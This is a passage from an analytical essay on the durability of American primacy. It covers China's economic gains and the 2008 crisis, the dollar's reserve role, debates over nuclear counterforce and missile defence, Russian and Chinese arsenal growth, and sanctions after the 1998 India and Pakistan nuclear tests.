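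On Beckley's own index, however, the American lead over China has fallen sharply. The index multiplies GDP by GDP per person and is designed to penalise large, poor populations. On the World Bank series in Statistics Times, the lead at purchasing power parity fell from about 34 to 1 in 2000, somewhat higher than Posen's shares give, to 2.4 to 1 in 2024. At market rates it fell from over 300 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The United States is still ahead, but its lead on the index at purchasing power parity is now about as large as its plain GDP lead in 2000, which Beckley thought misleading.

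Exports are the hardest evidence to interpret because they can indicate both weakness and strength. China's trade surplus reached a record $1.2 trillion in 2025, and CSIS calculates that net exports supplied almost a third of that year's growth, the highest share since 1997. Beckley could point to this as a sign of weak demand at home. But the surplus also means that other countries have come to depend on Chinese factories, which let Beijing answer American tariffs in 2025 by limiting rare earth exports.

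In 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast that China's output at market exchange rates would rise from 63 percent of America's that year to 70 percent in 2030, about the same share as in 2020. At purchasing power parity, it expected China's lead to widen, with output reaching 146 percent of America's in 2030, according to figures reproduced by Statistics Times.

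## The 2008 financial crisis and the belief that American dominance was over

The 2008 financial crisis changed beliefs about American power more than it changed the distribution of power. It left the United States poorer than it would otherwise have been and persuaded many people, some of them in Beijing, that the American era was ending. China gained on the United States gradually, but foreign opinion of American power changed within about three years.

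### Output, debt and growth

American output fell by about 4 percent between the end of 2007 and the middle of 2009, and unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009. By 2012 output was only 4 percent higher than in 2007. If it had grown by 2.5 percent a year, a little below the pace of the preceding years, it would have been 13 percent higher, so actual output was about 8 percent below that level. Some of the shortfall would have occurred even without the crisis, because a large generation of workers was starting to retire.

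China's exports collapsed in November 2008. The government announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan, about $586 billion, and told state banks to lend. Shaun Breslin, a British specialist on China, writes that by most accounts China had a "good crisis", growing by 8.6 percent in 2009 while much of the world was in recession. China overtook Germany as the world's largest exporter and, in 2010, Japan as the second-largest economy. Its output grew by about 57 percent between 2007 and 2012.

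One can estimate how much of China's gain on the United States came from the American slump:

1. Measured in constant prices, Chinese output rose relative to American output by a factor of 1.57 / 1.04 = 1.51.
2. If American output had grown by 2.5 percent a year, the factor would have been 1.57 / 1.13 = 1.39.
3. Growth compounds, so the shares have to be compared in logarithms. Since ln 1.51 is 0.41 and ln 1.39 is 0.33, the slump accounts for about a fifth of the gain.

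A fifth is probably too high, because the crisis also slowed China, which had grown by 14 percent in 2007.

The slump did more damage to American public finances. Tax receipts fell while Congress paid for bailouts, unemployment benefits and a stimulus of its own, and federal debt held by investors rose from 35 percent of GDP in 2007 to 70 percent in 2012. The rising debt began to affect the armed forces in August 2011, when Congress capped federal spending in return for raising the limit on government borrowing. Military spending fell from nearly 5 percent of GDP in 2010 to about 3.5 percent in 2015, though the withdrawals from Iraq and Afghanistan would have lowered it in any case. China borrowed heavily too, mostly through local governments and companies. Its total debt rose from roughly 140 percent of GDP in 2008 to more than 180 percent in 2012.

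### Which country people thought was ahead

Every year from 2008, the Pew Research Center asked people in many countries to name the world's leading economic power. According to Quartz, they could choose the United States, China, Japan or the countries of the European Union. The table covers the fourteen countries that Pew polled every year. Fox Business' *More Viewing China, Not the U.S., as World's No. 1 Economic Power* gives the first and last rows, and *Growing Number of World's Population Believe That China is World's Leading Economic Power* (2012) gives the full series.

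| Year | Named the United States (%) | Named China (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 45 | 22 |
| 2009 | 46 | 27 |
| 2010 | 40 | 36 |
| 2011 | 41 | 35 |
| 2012 | 36 | 42 |

In Pew's surveys, the share of people naming the United States as the top economic power fell in 2010, when China was growing fast again and the United States was not. It had not fallen in 2009, a few months after Lehman Brothers failed. AP's *Pew survey finds China seen as top economic power* pointed out that the 2012 answers "do not reflect reality", since China's economy was still only about half the size of America's at market exchange rates. People in China were among those who still named the United States.

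Americans came to see China as the leading economic power earlier than most other publics did. In 2008, 41 percent of Americans named the United States and 30 percent named China, but by January 2011, 47 percent named China and 31 percent the United States, according to Pew Research Center's *China Top Economic Power* (2011). Gallup's *U.S. Surpasses China in Forecast for Economic Powerhouse*, which offered a longer list of countries, found that Americans already put China ahead in February 2008, seven months before Lehman failed, and that the two countries were about level a year later. Part of the belief in China's economic lead therefore predated the worst of the crisis, and the size of the change depends on the pollster.

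In the eighteen countries that the Pew Research Center polled in both 2009 and 2011, the median share of people who thought China would replace the United States as the leading superpower, or already had, rose from 40 percent to 47 percent, according to its report *China Seen Overtaking U.S. as Global Superpower*.

The belief that American dominance was over did not last. In Pew's 2017 survey of 38 countries, reproduced in beSpacific's *Pew*, a median of 42 percent named the United States as the leading economy and 32 percent named China. Opinion had shifted back toward the United States even though China's economy had kept growing faster than America's.

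Beliefs can affect the distribution of power even when they are wrong. Wohlforth's case for a stable unipolar world depends on other governments seeing that the United States is too far ahead to be worth challenging. A government that thinks the gap has closed may start a challenge it would otherwise have postponed.

### Whether Beijing changed course

Zheng and Lye (2008), in *The International Financial Crisis and China's External Response*, reported that in late 2008 many foreigners saw China, with $1.9 trillion in foreign reserves, as a "white knight" that might bail out the American economy, but they thought these expectations were inflated. In March 2009 Zhou Xiaochuan, the governor of China's central bank, proposed replacing the dollar with a reserve currency that belonged to no single country.

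Since the early 1990s China had followed a guideline from its former leader Deng Xiaoping, *tao guang yang hui*, usually translated as "hide capabilities and bide time". It meant avoiding conflict with the United States while the economy grew. Rush Doshi, an American scholar who later worked on China policy for President Biden, argues that Beijing abandoned this low profile because of the crisis. He makes the case in Brookings' *Hu’s to blame for China’s foreign assertiveness?* and in his book *The Long Game*:

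1. Deng and his successors Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao all said that the guideline depended on the "international balance of power". Doshi cites a speech by Jiang to China's ambassadors and remarks by Hu in 2003, both from the leaders' published works. The guideline would therefore expire once the balance had changed.
2. After 2008 Chinese leaders judged that it had changed.
3. In 2009 Hu told the ambassadors that China should "actively accomplish something". Deng's formula already included "accomplish something", but party texts treat the two halves as opposites, so stressing one meant retreating from the other.
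4. Policy followed. In the same speech Hu asked for a firmer line on territorial disputes and for a network of railways, roads and energy links to China's neighbours. The party's top committee reportedly approved work that year on turning an old Soviet hull into China's first aircraft carrier.

Doshi's main purpose is to show that Xi Jinping, who took over in 2012, inherited an assertive policy.

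The wording of Hu's speech is weaker evidence than Doshi suggests. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Wages Economic Diplomacy to Counter “China Threat” Theory* translates the new formula as "insist upon hiding one's capacities and biding one's time; enthusiastically seek [concrete] achievements". Hu strengthened both halves of the formula, adding "insist upon" to the first to reassure China's neighbours. South Korea's Asan Institute reports that the crisis made Western democracies look like "paper-tigers" to many Chinese leaders, but that they did not agree on how to move beyond Deng until Xi took power. Some of Doshi's other evidence predates the crisis. In 2003 Hu was worried about the sea lanes that carry China's oil, and the next year he gave the navy missions far from home.

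In *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013), Iain Johnston, a Harvard specialist on China, doubted that Chinese diplomacy had become more assertive in general. He complained that people who called China newly assertive seldom defined the word. He took it to mean diplomacy that explicitly threatens another country with clearly harsher consequences than before, and compared seven events of 2009 and 2010 with earlier Chinese behaviour. When President Obama met the Dalai Lama, China's protest was slightly milder than in 2007. When Obama approved arms sales to Taiwan, China threatened for the first time to punish the American manufacturers, but Johnston found no sign that it did. At the Copenhagen climate conference, China defended a position it had held since the early 1990s. The South China Sea was the only case in which both its words and its actions hardened fairly sharply.

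Johnston also traced some of the belief in a new assertiveness to poor reporting. In April 2010 The New York Times, relying on one anonymous official, reported that China had declared the South China Sea a "core interest" like Taiwan and Tibet. At least 36 percent of later American news coverage of the claim derived from that article, though an American official who attended the meeting denied that any Chinese official had said it. Reports that China had cut off rare earth exports to Japan that September were also doubtful. He examined Japanese customs records for six categories of rare earths at four ports. In 46 percent of the cases imports rose from August to September, and in 17 percent they rose again in October, when an embargo should have stopped them.

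Johnston found no evidence that Hu, Xi or Dai Bingguo, the senior official for foreign affairs, believed that power had shifted decisively, which counts against the idea that the crisis had emboldened Beijing. Chinese think tanks were still arguing in 2010 about whether such a shift had happened, and that December Dai published an essay, with the leadership's approval, that reaffirmed Deng's approach.

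His critics disputed both his definition and the weight he gave to events at sea. *Debating China's Assertiveness* (2014), a letter in the same journal, called his definition too narrow, and a paper summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative pointed to China's greater readiness to threaten and display force in the waters off its coasts. In an article republished by Brookings, Thomas Christensen, a former official in the George W. Bush administration, agreed that China had become abrasive. He attributed this partly to its leaders' fear of nationalist criticism at home.

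Johnston wrote before the party published Hu's 2009 speech in full, in 2016, and Hu did ask for a firmer line in it. The two accounts are compatible if that line applied mainly to territory, where Johnston also found a change. It is harder to show that the crisis caused this change. Chinese ships harassed the *Impeccable*, an American surveillance vessel, in March 2009, months before the speech. Beijing also made many more statements about sovereignty that spring, partly in reply to new maritime claims by the Philippines, Malaysia and Vietnam. The crisis probably hastened a change that China's growth would have produced within a few years anyway.

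### The dollars that the Federal Reserve lent

Foreign banks were borrowing from the United States even as foreigners concluded that its dominance was over. European banks had bought American mortgage securities with short-term dollar loans that they had to keep renewing. When lenders stopped trusting them, the banks needed perhaps $1 trillion or more, and their own central banks could not print dollars.

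The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supplied the dollars through *swap lines*:

1. It gives a foreign central bank dollars and receives the same value of that bank's currency.
2. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to commercial banks in its own country, and loses money if they fail to repay.
3. On an agreed date the two central banks reverse the exchange at the original rate, and the foreign one pays interest.

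The Federal Reserve's first dollar swap lines, in December 2007, let the European Central Bank borrow up to $20 billion and the Swiss National Bank up to $4 billion. In October 2008 the Federal Reserve removed the limits for those two and for the central banks of Britain and Japan, then offered up to $30 billion each to those of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. Fourteen central banks eventually had lines. They owed more than $580 billion at the peak in December 2008, about a quarter of the Federal Reserve's assets, and repaid it all.

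The Federal Reserve chose which foreign central banks could borrow dollars, and turned down some, including Indonesia's. No other central bank could have taken over this lending. Investors frightened by the American crisis also bought US government bonds, and the dollar rose by more than 20 percent against other major currencies between July 2008 and March 2009. The crisis weakened the American economy but made the rest of the world more dependent on the Federal Reserve. This gave Washington influence in an emergency, but it asked for no political obedience in return, and China had such large reserves that it did not need to borrow.

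The American political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2012, and later in his book *The System Worked*, that global economic institutions had coped better than most people believed. World trade fell by about 12 percent in 2009 but recovered far faster than in the 1930s. The G20, a group of large rich and developing economies, agreed in April 2009 to triple the lending resources of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to $750 billion, and most governments avoided a tariff war. Drezner credits much of this to continued American leadership and to China, which had done well under the existing rules and wanted to keep them.

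His case is strongest for the first two years. Europe then had its own debt crisis, and the Doha trade talks never recovered. Congress took until December 2015 to approve a 2010 agreement that gave China more votes in the IMF. By then China had founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Britain and other American allies joined against Washington's advice.

### Layne, Nye and Wohlforth

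Layne kept predicting the end of unipolarity after his 1993 forecast had failed. In *Twilight of the Pax Americana* (2009), Layne and Schwarz wrote that the crisis had enormously accelerated a shift of wealth towards China. In *This Time It's Real* (International Studies Quarterly, 2012), Layne declared that unipolarity was ending. He attributed this to the rise of new great powers, above all China, and to American debt, which he expected to force military cuts and endanger the dollar's position.

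Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, replied to Layne in the same issue with *The Twenty-First Century Will Not Be a Post-American World* (Nye, 2012). He wrote that Layne, who used to challenge the conventional wisdom, had become part of a new one. Nye cited Pew's finding that in 15 of 22 countries most people thought China would replace the United States as the leading superpower or already had. Such polls are poor evidence of whether American dominance was ending, as their later reversal showed.

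Wohlforth (2012) also replied, criticizing Layne's method in *How Not to Evaluate Theories*. China's growth does not refute Wohlforth's theory, because growing richer is not balancing, and by 2012 no balancing coalition had formed. But the theory had also led him to expect a long unipolar era, and on that point Layne had the stronger case. Brooks and Wohlforth later conceded that the concept of unipolarity was "totally inadequate" for measuring how the American position had changed since 1991. They still expected the United States to remain the only superpower for a long time, and put China in a class by itself.

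Layne was right about the military cuts. His warning about the dollar has fared worse.

### The dollar since 1999

According to IMF figures, the dollar's share of the currency reserves held by central banks was about 71 percent in 1999, when the euro was introduced, and about 64 percent at the end of 2007. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 57.1 percent, according to Econbrowser's *US Dollar Reserves, US-Iran War +1 Month*. The share therefore fell about seven points in the eight years before the crisis and another seven in the eighteen years after it.

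Part of the movement in the dollar's share of reserves comes from exchange rates. The IMF reports the shares in dollars, so they change even if no central bank buys or sells anything (Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz 2025, *Dollar's Share of Reserves Held Steady in Second Quarter*). Suppose a bank holds $57.80 in dollars and $42.20 worth of other currencies. If the others rise by 6 percent, they are worth $44.73, and the dollar's share falls from 57.8 to 56.4 percent. The actual share fell similarly in the second quarter of 2025, from 57.79 to 56.32 percent (Nephew and Gweder 2025, *US Dollar's Share of Foreign Reserves Is Little Changed in Exchange-Rate-Adjusted Terms*). Asia Business Daily's *IMF* described that as the lowest level since 1995, but the IMF attributed 92 percent of the fall to currency movements, according to Strohecker and Ranasinghe of Reuters.

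The yuan has gained little from the dollar's decline and makes up only about 2 percent of reserves. Central banks have moved more into smaller currencies, such as the Canadian and Australian dollars, and into gold, which the IMF's currency shares leave out. bne IntelliNews' *Dollar's grip on global reserves slips to lowest level this century* reports three years of record central-bank demand for gold. The European Central Bank put the dollar's share of reserves, including gold, at 46 percent at the end of 2024.

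The dollar has held up better in currency trading and payments. It was on one side of 89 percent of foreign-exchange trades in April 2025, compared with 90 percent in 2001. In 2025 it also accounted for nearly half the value of international payments sent through SWIFT, the main interbank messaging network, while the yuan accounted for about 3 percent.

Several governments have tried to depend less on the dollar, especially since Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022. Russia and China now settle most of their trade in roubles and yuan, and China uses the yuan for more than a quarter of its total goods trade. China has also cut its reported holdings of American government bonds from $1.3 trillion in 2013 to under $700 billion in late 2025, though it may hold more through other countries. Its central bank has currency swap lines with about forty others, and in 2023 Argentina used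 yuan from its swap line to repay the IMF. CIPS, the payment system China opened in 2015, handled 175 trillion yuan (about $24 trillion) in 2024, an amount that its American counterpart, CHIPS, handles in less than three weeks.

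## Nuclear retaliation as a limit on the strongest state

In 1999 the Russian economy was less than half the size of the Dutch economy at market exchange rates. The Russian army had lost a war in Chechnya three years earlier, and the navy's missile submarines seldom went to sea. The United States still could not have conquered Russia, because the Russians had several thousand long-range nuclear warheads, and a few dozen could have wrecked the largest American cities. China's twenty or so long-range missiles gave it similar protection. American superiority in money, ships and satellites therefore gave the United States much less power over these two countries than over Iraq or Serbia.

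Both relied on a *second-strike force*, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and hit the attacker in reply. A government with such a force can lose every battle and still destroy its enemy's cities.

### What a disarming strike requires

An attacker could escape retaliation only by destroying the other side's weapons first. Strategists call an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons, as opposed to its cities, *counterforce*. To disarm a nuclear power completely, the attacker has to do three things:

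1. Find every weapon. Missile silos, which are reinforced shafts in the ground, show up in satellite photographs and never move, but submarines and missiles on heavy trucks do.
2. Hit all of them at almost the same moment. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and perhaps half as long from a submarine near the coast. The victim can fire anything the first wave misses, and may fire everything if its radars give enough warning.
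3. Stop what is left, either by shooting down the surviving missiles or by cutting the links that carry the order to launch them.

Defenders can protect their nuclear weapons from a first strike by hardening them in silos and bunkers, hiding them, or building many of several kinds. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* describes these methods in a 2017 summary by the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press of their own research.

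A few nuclear weapons that survive a first strike are usually enough to deter one. In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, an exchange of letters (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), the Belgian political scientist Tom Sauer argued that one accurate and invulnerable weapon would be sufficient, because he could hardly imagine an American interest worth a major city. James Wirtz, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, cited an older estimate that 100 large warheads aimed at American cities could promptly kill between 25 and 66 million people. If a president considers losing one city ten times worse than losing the dispute, a 10 percent chance of losing the city cancels the gain from winning.

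The attacked country's surviving leaders might decide not to retaliate, since the attacker would probably have enough weapons left to destroy the rest of the country. But an attacker that counted on this would risk losing its own cities.

### A worked example

Suppose a country has 200 missile silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at each. Each warhead has a 0.9 chance of destroying its silo, and one failure does not make another more likely.

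1. A silo survives only if both warheads fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
2. On average, 200 × 0.01 = 2 silos survive.
3. The chance that none survives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.
4. Now add 20 mobile launchers, and let the attacker destroy each with probability 0.95. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent.
5. The chance of destroying everything is 0.13 × 0.36, or about 5 percent.

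The attacker would destroy about 99 percent of the force and still face a 95 percent chance of retaliation. Aiming four warheads at each silo would raise the chance of destroying all 200 to 98 percent. But the chance of destroying the whole force would still be only about 35 percent, because extra warheads do not help against launchers the attacker has not found.

This result assumes that warheads fail independently. If one fault, such as a guidance error, affected many warheads at once, most attacks would succeed completely and a few would fail badly. This would raise the chance of complete success without changing the average number of survivors.

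The figure of 0.95 for mobile launchers overstates an attacker's likely success. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 Scud missiles from trucks and fixed sites, and the coalition saw 42 of the launches. According to the Atlantic Council, its aircraft got close enough to attack in only eight cases and had no confirmed launcher kills. The coalition controlled the air over Iraq, which no attacker could expect to do over Russia.

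### Lieber and Press on an American first strike

In *The End of MAD?*, Lieber and Press (2006) modelled a nuclear attack on the real Russian forces of the time and argued that the United States was close to being able to disarm Russia. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

In their model, the United States fired 2,890 warheads at 799 targets, between three and four at each, in a surprise peacetime attack. Russia's submarines were in port, its bombers were on a few runways, and its mobile missiles were in their garrisons. The United States had brought its forces to full readiness without Russia noticing, and Russia did not launch before the first warheads landed.

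Under these assumptions, the United States could destroy Russia's entire long-range nuclear force. Lieber and Press concluded that it was on the verge of *nuclear primacy*, the ability to disarm any other major power with a first strike. In their view, this was because American weapons had become more accurate, Russia's forces had decayed, and China was modernizing its arsenal very slowly. They thought such a strike would probably fail against an alerted Russia.

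### What the critics disputed

Pavel Podvig, a Russian specialist on nuclear forces, challenged the evidence for American nuclear primacy. In *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), he pointed out that the United States had also cut its forces, from 1,000 land-based long-range missiles in 1990 to 500 and from 33 missile submarines to 14, so shrinking numbers did not prove that Russia's arsenal was decaying. He knew of some evidence that up to a quarter of Russia's mobile missiles might be in the field in normal times, and he thought the gaps in Russian radar coverage were too small to hide a full attack.

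Lieber and Press replied in the comments that experts had told them of periods when no Russian mobile missiles were on patrol. They admitted that nobody had solid evidence. If they were right, Russia had no second-strike force on some days, and an American president probably could not have been sure which days those were.

Podvig's more important objection was about surprise. Russian planners had always assumed that a period of tension would precede a war, giving them time to send missiles into the forests and submarines to sea. Wirtz argued that a president might be able to achieve surprise in quiet times but would have no reason to attack, while in a crisis the president might have a reason but Russia would already have dispersed its weapons. He wrote that American officials would need "nerves of steel or brains of lead" to attack on the model's assumptions.

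He also estimated that a successful attack would probably kill or injure about 25 million Russians. It would use up most of the American long-range arsenal, so it might leave the United States temporarily weaker in nuclear weapons than Britain, France or China.

Lieber and Press answered that none of the letters disputed their central finding, that a disarming strike was technically possible. That is fair, but Russia's nuclear force only had to make the outcome uncertain to deter a strike, and by Lieber and Press's own account, ordinary precautions in a crisis would have done that.

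Jeffrey Lantis, another American political scientist, saw no practical gain for the United States from nuclear primacy in its dealings with Iran, North Korea or China. The article may even have done some harm. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reported that Russian commentators rejected its reasoning as flawed and irresponsible and speculated about why anyone had published it.

### Better sensors

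Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, shifted the argument from Russia's weakness to technology. They estimated that a warhead fired from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. In their example of an attack on 200 silos, two 1985 warheads per silo would have left about 166 intact, while two modern warheads per silo would leave two.

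Some analysts argued that hidden weapons were also becoming easier to find. Radar satellites, drones and unattended ground sensors can monitor far more territory than anyone could in 1991, and computers can pass the results to commanders quickly. Submarines had never been perfectly safe either. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

Saperstein, a physicist at Wayne State University, replied that Lieber and Press had not shown any serious threat to missile submarines deep in the oceans. Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT accepted that silos were vulnerable, but noted that governments had known this for decades and had put weapons on submarines and trucks for that reason. They complained that the article listed improvements in finding weapons but hardly any in hiding them, such as jamming sensors or attacking satellites.

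The outcome is uncertain because technologies such as satellites can help both the attacker and the defender. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that the commercial company Planet can photograph a given place about six times a day with 21 small satellites that cost less than $5 million each, and plans to raise this to 30 times a day. With six photographs a day, a launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be up to 160 kilometres away by the next one. With 30, the distance falls to 32 kilometres, though the launcher can still move while the attacking missile is in flight. The defender can use hundreds of small, cheap satellites to carry warnings and launch orders, and an attacker would struggle to destroy them all. Fetter and Sankaran expect machine learning to help both sides too.

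Lieber and Press conceded that countermeasures can work, and argued that rich countries would find it easier to protect their weapons than poor countries would. This is probably the soundest part of their case. Better sensors threaten a state with a few dozen missiles and noisy submarines more than they threaten Russia.

### Missile defence

Missile defence is most useful against a force already reduced by a first strike. Suppose the attacker in the worked example can also shoot down each surviving missile with probability 0.8, and that each missile carries one warhead and no decoys. The chance that a given silo survives and gets a warhead through falls from 0.01 to 0.002, and the chance for a mobile launcher falls from 0.05 to 0.01. The attacker's chance of escaping unharmed rises from 5 percent to about 55 percent (0.998²⁰⁰ × 0.99²⁰). Against an undamaged force of 220 missiles, the same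 defence would let 44 through on average. A defence that is useless against a full attack could therefore make a first strike look almost reasonable, and Russian and Chinese officials have long objected to American missile defences for this reason.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to very small missile defences. President George W. Bush withdrew from it in June 2002 because he wanted protection against small arsenals such as the one North Korea was trying to build. The system he began has 44 interceptors, based in Alaska and California, and has hit its target in slightly more than half of its tests. If the operators fired four interceptors at each incoming warhead, they could engage eleven warheads, whereas Russia can launch well over a thousand.

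In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, later named Golden Dome, to protect the country from Russia and China as well. That May he put its cost at $175 billion. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles in the first few minutes after launch, before they release their warheads and decoys. Because the interceptors would circle the Earth, most would be out of range at any moment, and the system would need very many to keep a few within reach. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that the orbiting part alone could cost up to $542 billion over twenty years, for a system able to stop one or two North Korean missiles. An attacker can also build more missiles, usually for less than the defender pays to stop them. But Russia and China have to plan for what the system might do in fifteen years, and both have been adding weapons.

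### How Russia and China responded

In 2006 and 2007, Lieber and Press and their critics disagreed about how Russia and China would respond to American nuclear superiority. Lieber and Press expected both countries to build more weapons and keep them at higher readiness. Sauer, one of the critics, expected neither to do much, because neither feared an attack. Lieber and Press were largely right, and the weapons that followed undid much of the primacy they had described.

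Russia put most of its land-based missiles on trucks. In 2006 Podvig thought it might have as few as 150 land-based missiles by the end of the decade. The table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 324, of which 198 are mobile. If an attacker could destroy each mobile launcher with probability 0.95, about ten would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 1 in 26,000. This calculation assumes that Russia has dispersed the launchers, since those parked in their garrisons are as easy to hit as silos. Russia also assigns 928 warheads to missiles on thirteen submarines.

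The same table includes three Sirena-M missiles that carry a command module instead of a warhead. Russia has had such missiles since the 1980s, as part of a system called Perimeter. If an attack destroyed the normal communication links, they would fly over the missile bases and broadcast the launch order. Podvig believes Moscow never deployed a version that would retaliate automatically, although popular accounts describe Perimeter as such a "Dead Hand."

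President Putin presented several new weapons in March 2018 and explicitly tied them to the American withdrawal from the missile-defence treaty. Avangard is a glider that a rocket carries to high speed. It then manoeuvres towards its target, which makes it hard to intercept. Russia has twelve. Sarmat, a heavy missile with ten warheads, has been repeatedly delayed, so Russia still uses 40 Soviet missiles from 1988 in its place. Putin also announced a cruise missile and an underwater drone, both with nuclear engines. These weapons add little to Russia's second strike as long as American defences remain small, and are mostly insurance against a system like Golden Dome.

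China's change was larger. Mao had wanted a small force, and China kept one for four decades. In 2005 the American analyst Jeffrey Lewis put the arsenal at 80 to 130 warheads, and according to Sauer only about 30 of them could reach another continent. The Federation of American Scientists, which makes the most widely used public estimates, put the total at about 200, half its earlier figure. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* that it had reached about 600 by 2025.

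| Year | Estimated Chinese warheads | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 80–130 | Lewis, as cited in Lantis and colleagues |
| About 2006 | About 200 | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2020 | Low 200s | Pentagon |
| 2023 | More than 500 | Pentagon |
| 2025 | About 600 | Kristensen and colleagues |
| 2030 (projection) | More than 1,000 | Pentagon |
| 2035 (projection) | 1,500 | Pentagon, as cited in Lieber and Press (2023) |

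The projections may be too high, because the federation noted in the 2000s that American intelligence had repeatedly overestimated Chinese plans. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than a third of the current Russian or American total, including retired warheads, according to figures in Breaking Defense (2025). China also keeps most of its warheads in storage. Kristensen (2026) estimates that about 34 were on missiles in January 2026, though the estimate is quite uncertain.

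In 2021 American researchers found three new fields of silos, about 320 in all, in satellite photographs of northern China. Even if one warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo, an attacker would have to aim at all of them, including any that were empty. Aiming two warheads at each would take 640, about 41 percent of the 1,550 that the United States could deploy under its last treaty with Russia, and the United States would need the rest to deter Russia. China has also been building radars and satellites that could let it launch its silo missiles before an attack arrived. It has missiles on trucks and submarines too, though American forces have a better chance of tracking Chinese submarines than Russian ones.

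The Wire China's *Why China's nuclear ambitions are worrying the world* reports that Beijing denies ever engaging in a nuclear arms race. Fear of a disarming strike was probably not the only motive for its nuclear build-up. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* quotes Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, who writes that Chinese leaders believed their country's apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness and wanted to undermine "US confidence in its overall dominance". On this account, the build-up has as much to do with Taiwan and status as with survival.

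### After New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It also let each side inspect the other's bases, but inspections stopped in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump preferred to seek a new treaty, and New START expired in February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). Its expiry left the two largest arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades.

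Russia could now increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent by loading stored ones onto existing missiles and bombers. Loading bombers would take hours or days, submarines months, and land-based missiles years. The number deployed today is uncertain. Grey Dynamics' *Signal and Substance* compares an American admiral's figure of about 2,600 Russian strategic warheads with the federation's 1,796, but the admiral included warheads that were not deployed, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

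Neither country needs more warheads to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Extra warheads on submarines would do little harm to stability, since an attacker has to find the submarine first. Extra warheads on silo missiles make an attack more tempting, because two attacking warheads could destroy a missile carrying ten. The end of inspections may matter more than the end of the limits, since each side will rely on its satellites and spies to count the other's weapons, and planners who are unsure tend to assume the worst.

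### What retaliation protects

A second-strike force protects a state's survival and its core territory. No country has tried to conquer a state that it knew to have nuclear weapons. Such a state has little reason to fear an invasion aimed at its capital, and a stronger power cannot tax it or redraw its main borders without its consent. Russia's and China's arsenals were therefore enough to keep the United States from becoming a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

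The protection nuclear weapons give weakens quickly as the stakes fall. A threat to start a nuclear war is believable when a government is about to lose its country, since it has little left to lose. It is much less believable over a distant island, which is why Argentina could seize the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982 without nuclear weapons of its own. Ukrainian troops held part of Russia's Kursk region for months after August 2024, despite repeated Russian nuclear threats. Russia's nuclear weapons did not stop NATO from bombing Serbia in 1999 or Western governments from freezing Russian reserves in 2022, and China's did not stop Western governments from denying it advanced chips.

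In conflicts that fall between these cases, neither side can know in advance what would provoke nuclear use. China treats Taiwan as part of its core territory, but the island governs itself and has American support. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) argues that deterring nuclear use during a conventional war will be much harder than most analysts believe. A government losing such a war may use a few nuclear weapons to force a halt, well before enemy troops advance on its capital. An American president who wanted to fight China over Taiwan would have to guess at what point China might do this.

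Nuclear weapons also do not hold a country together. The Soviet Union had some 30,000 warheads when it dissolved in December 1991, and its government found no way to use them to prevent the breakup.

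## India, Pakistan and North Korea get nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons protected Russia and China from conquest, and the United States tried for decades to stop other governments from getting them. After 1991 there was no rival superpower to obstruct it, but India and Pakistan still tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

### The tests of 1998 and the sanctions

India set off five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, its first tests since 1974, and surprised American intelligence agencies. President Clinton called Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times and offered him aid if Pakistan did not test, but Pakistan announced six tests at the end of the month. Neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognizes only the five states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers.

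Under a law known as the Glenn amendment, Clinton had to cut both countries off from arms sales, most bank loans and all American aid except food and humanitarian relief. He also had to oppose their applications to the World Bank and the IMF. The Congressional Research Service traced how quickly the sanctions came off:

- July 1998: Congress exempted credit for buying American farm goods. The Senate voted 98 to 0, days before a wheat auction in Pakistan, the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat.
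- November 1998: Clinton used a new one-year power to restore bank lending, trade finance and military training.
- October 1999: Congress made the power permanent and extended it to the military sanctions.
- September 2001: President George W. Bush lifted the rest, apart from export controls on four Indian and 20 Pakistani organisations and their subsidiaries.

The law of October 1999 also let the president waive older sanctions on Pakistan. Pakistan had received little American aid since 1990, when the first President Bush could no longer certify that it had no bomb. The law left Pakistan better off under American non-proliferation law than at any time since 1990, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*. The Pakistani army overthrew the elected government the day after House and Senate negotiators settled the law's text, but Congress passed it with almost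 no discussion of the coup. In the same week, the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which Washington had been urging India and Pakistan to sign.

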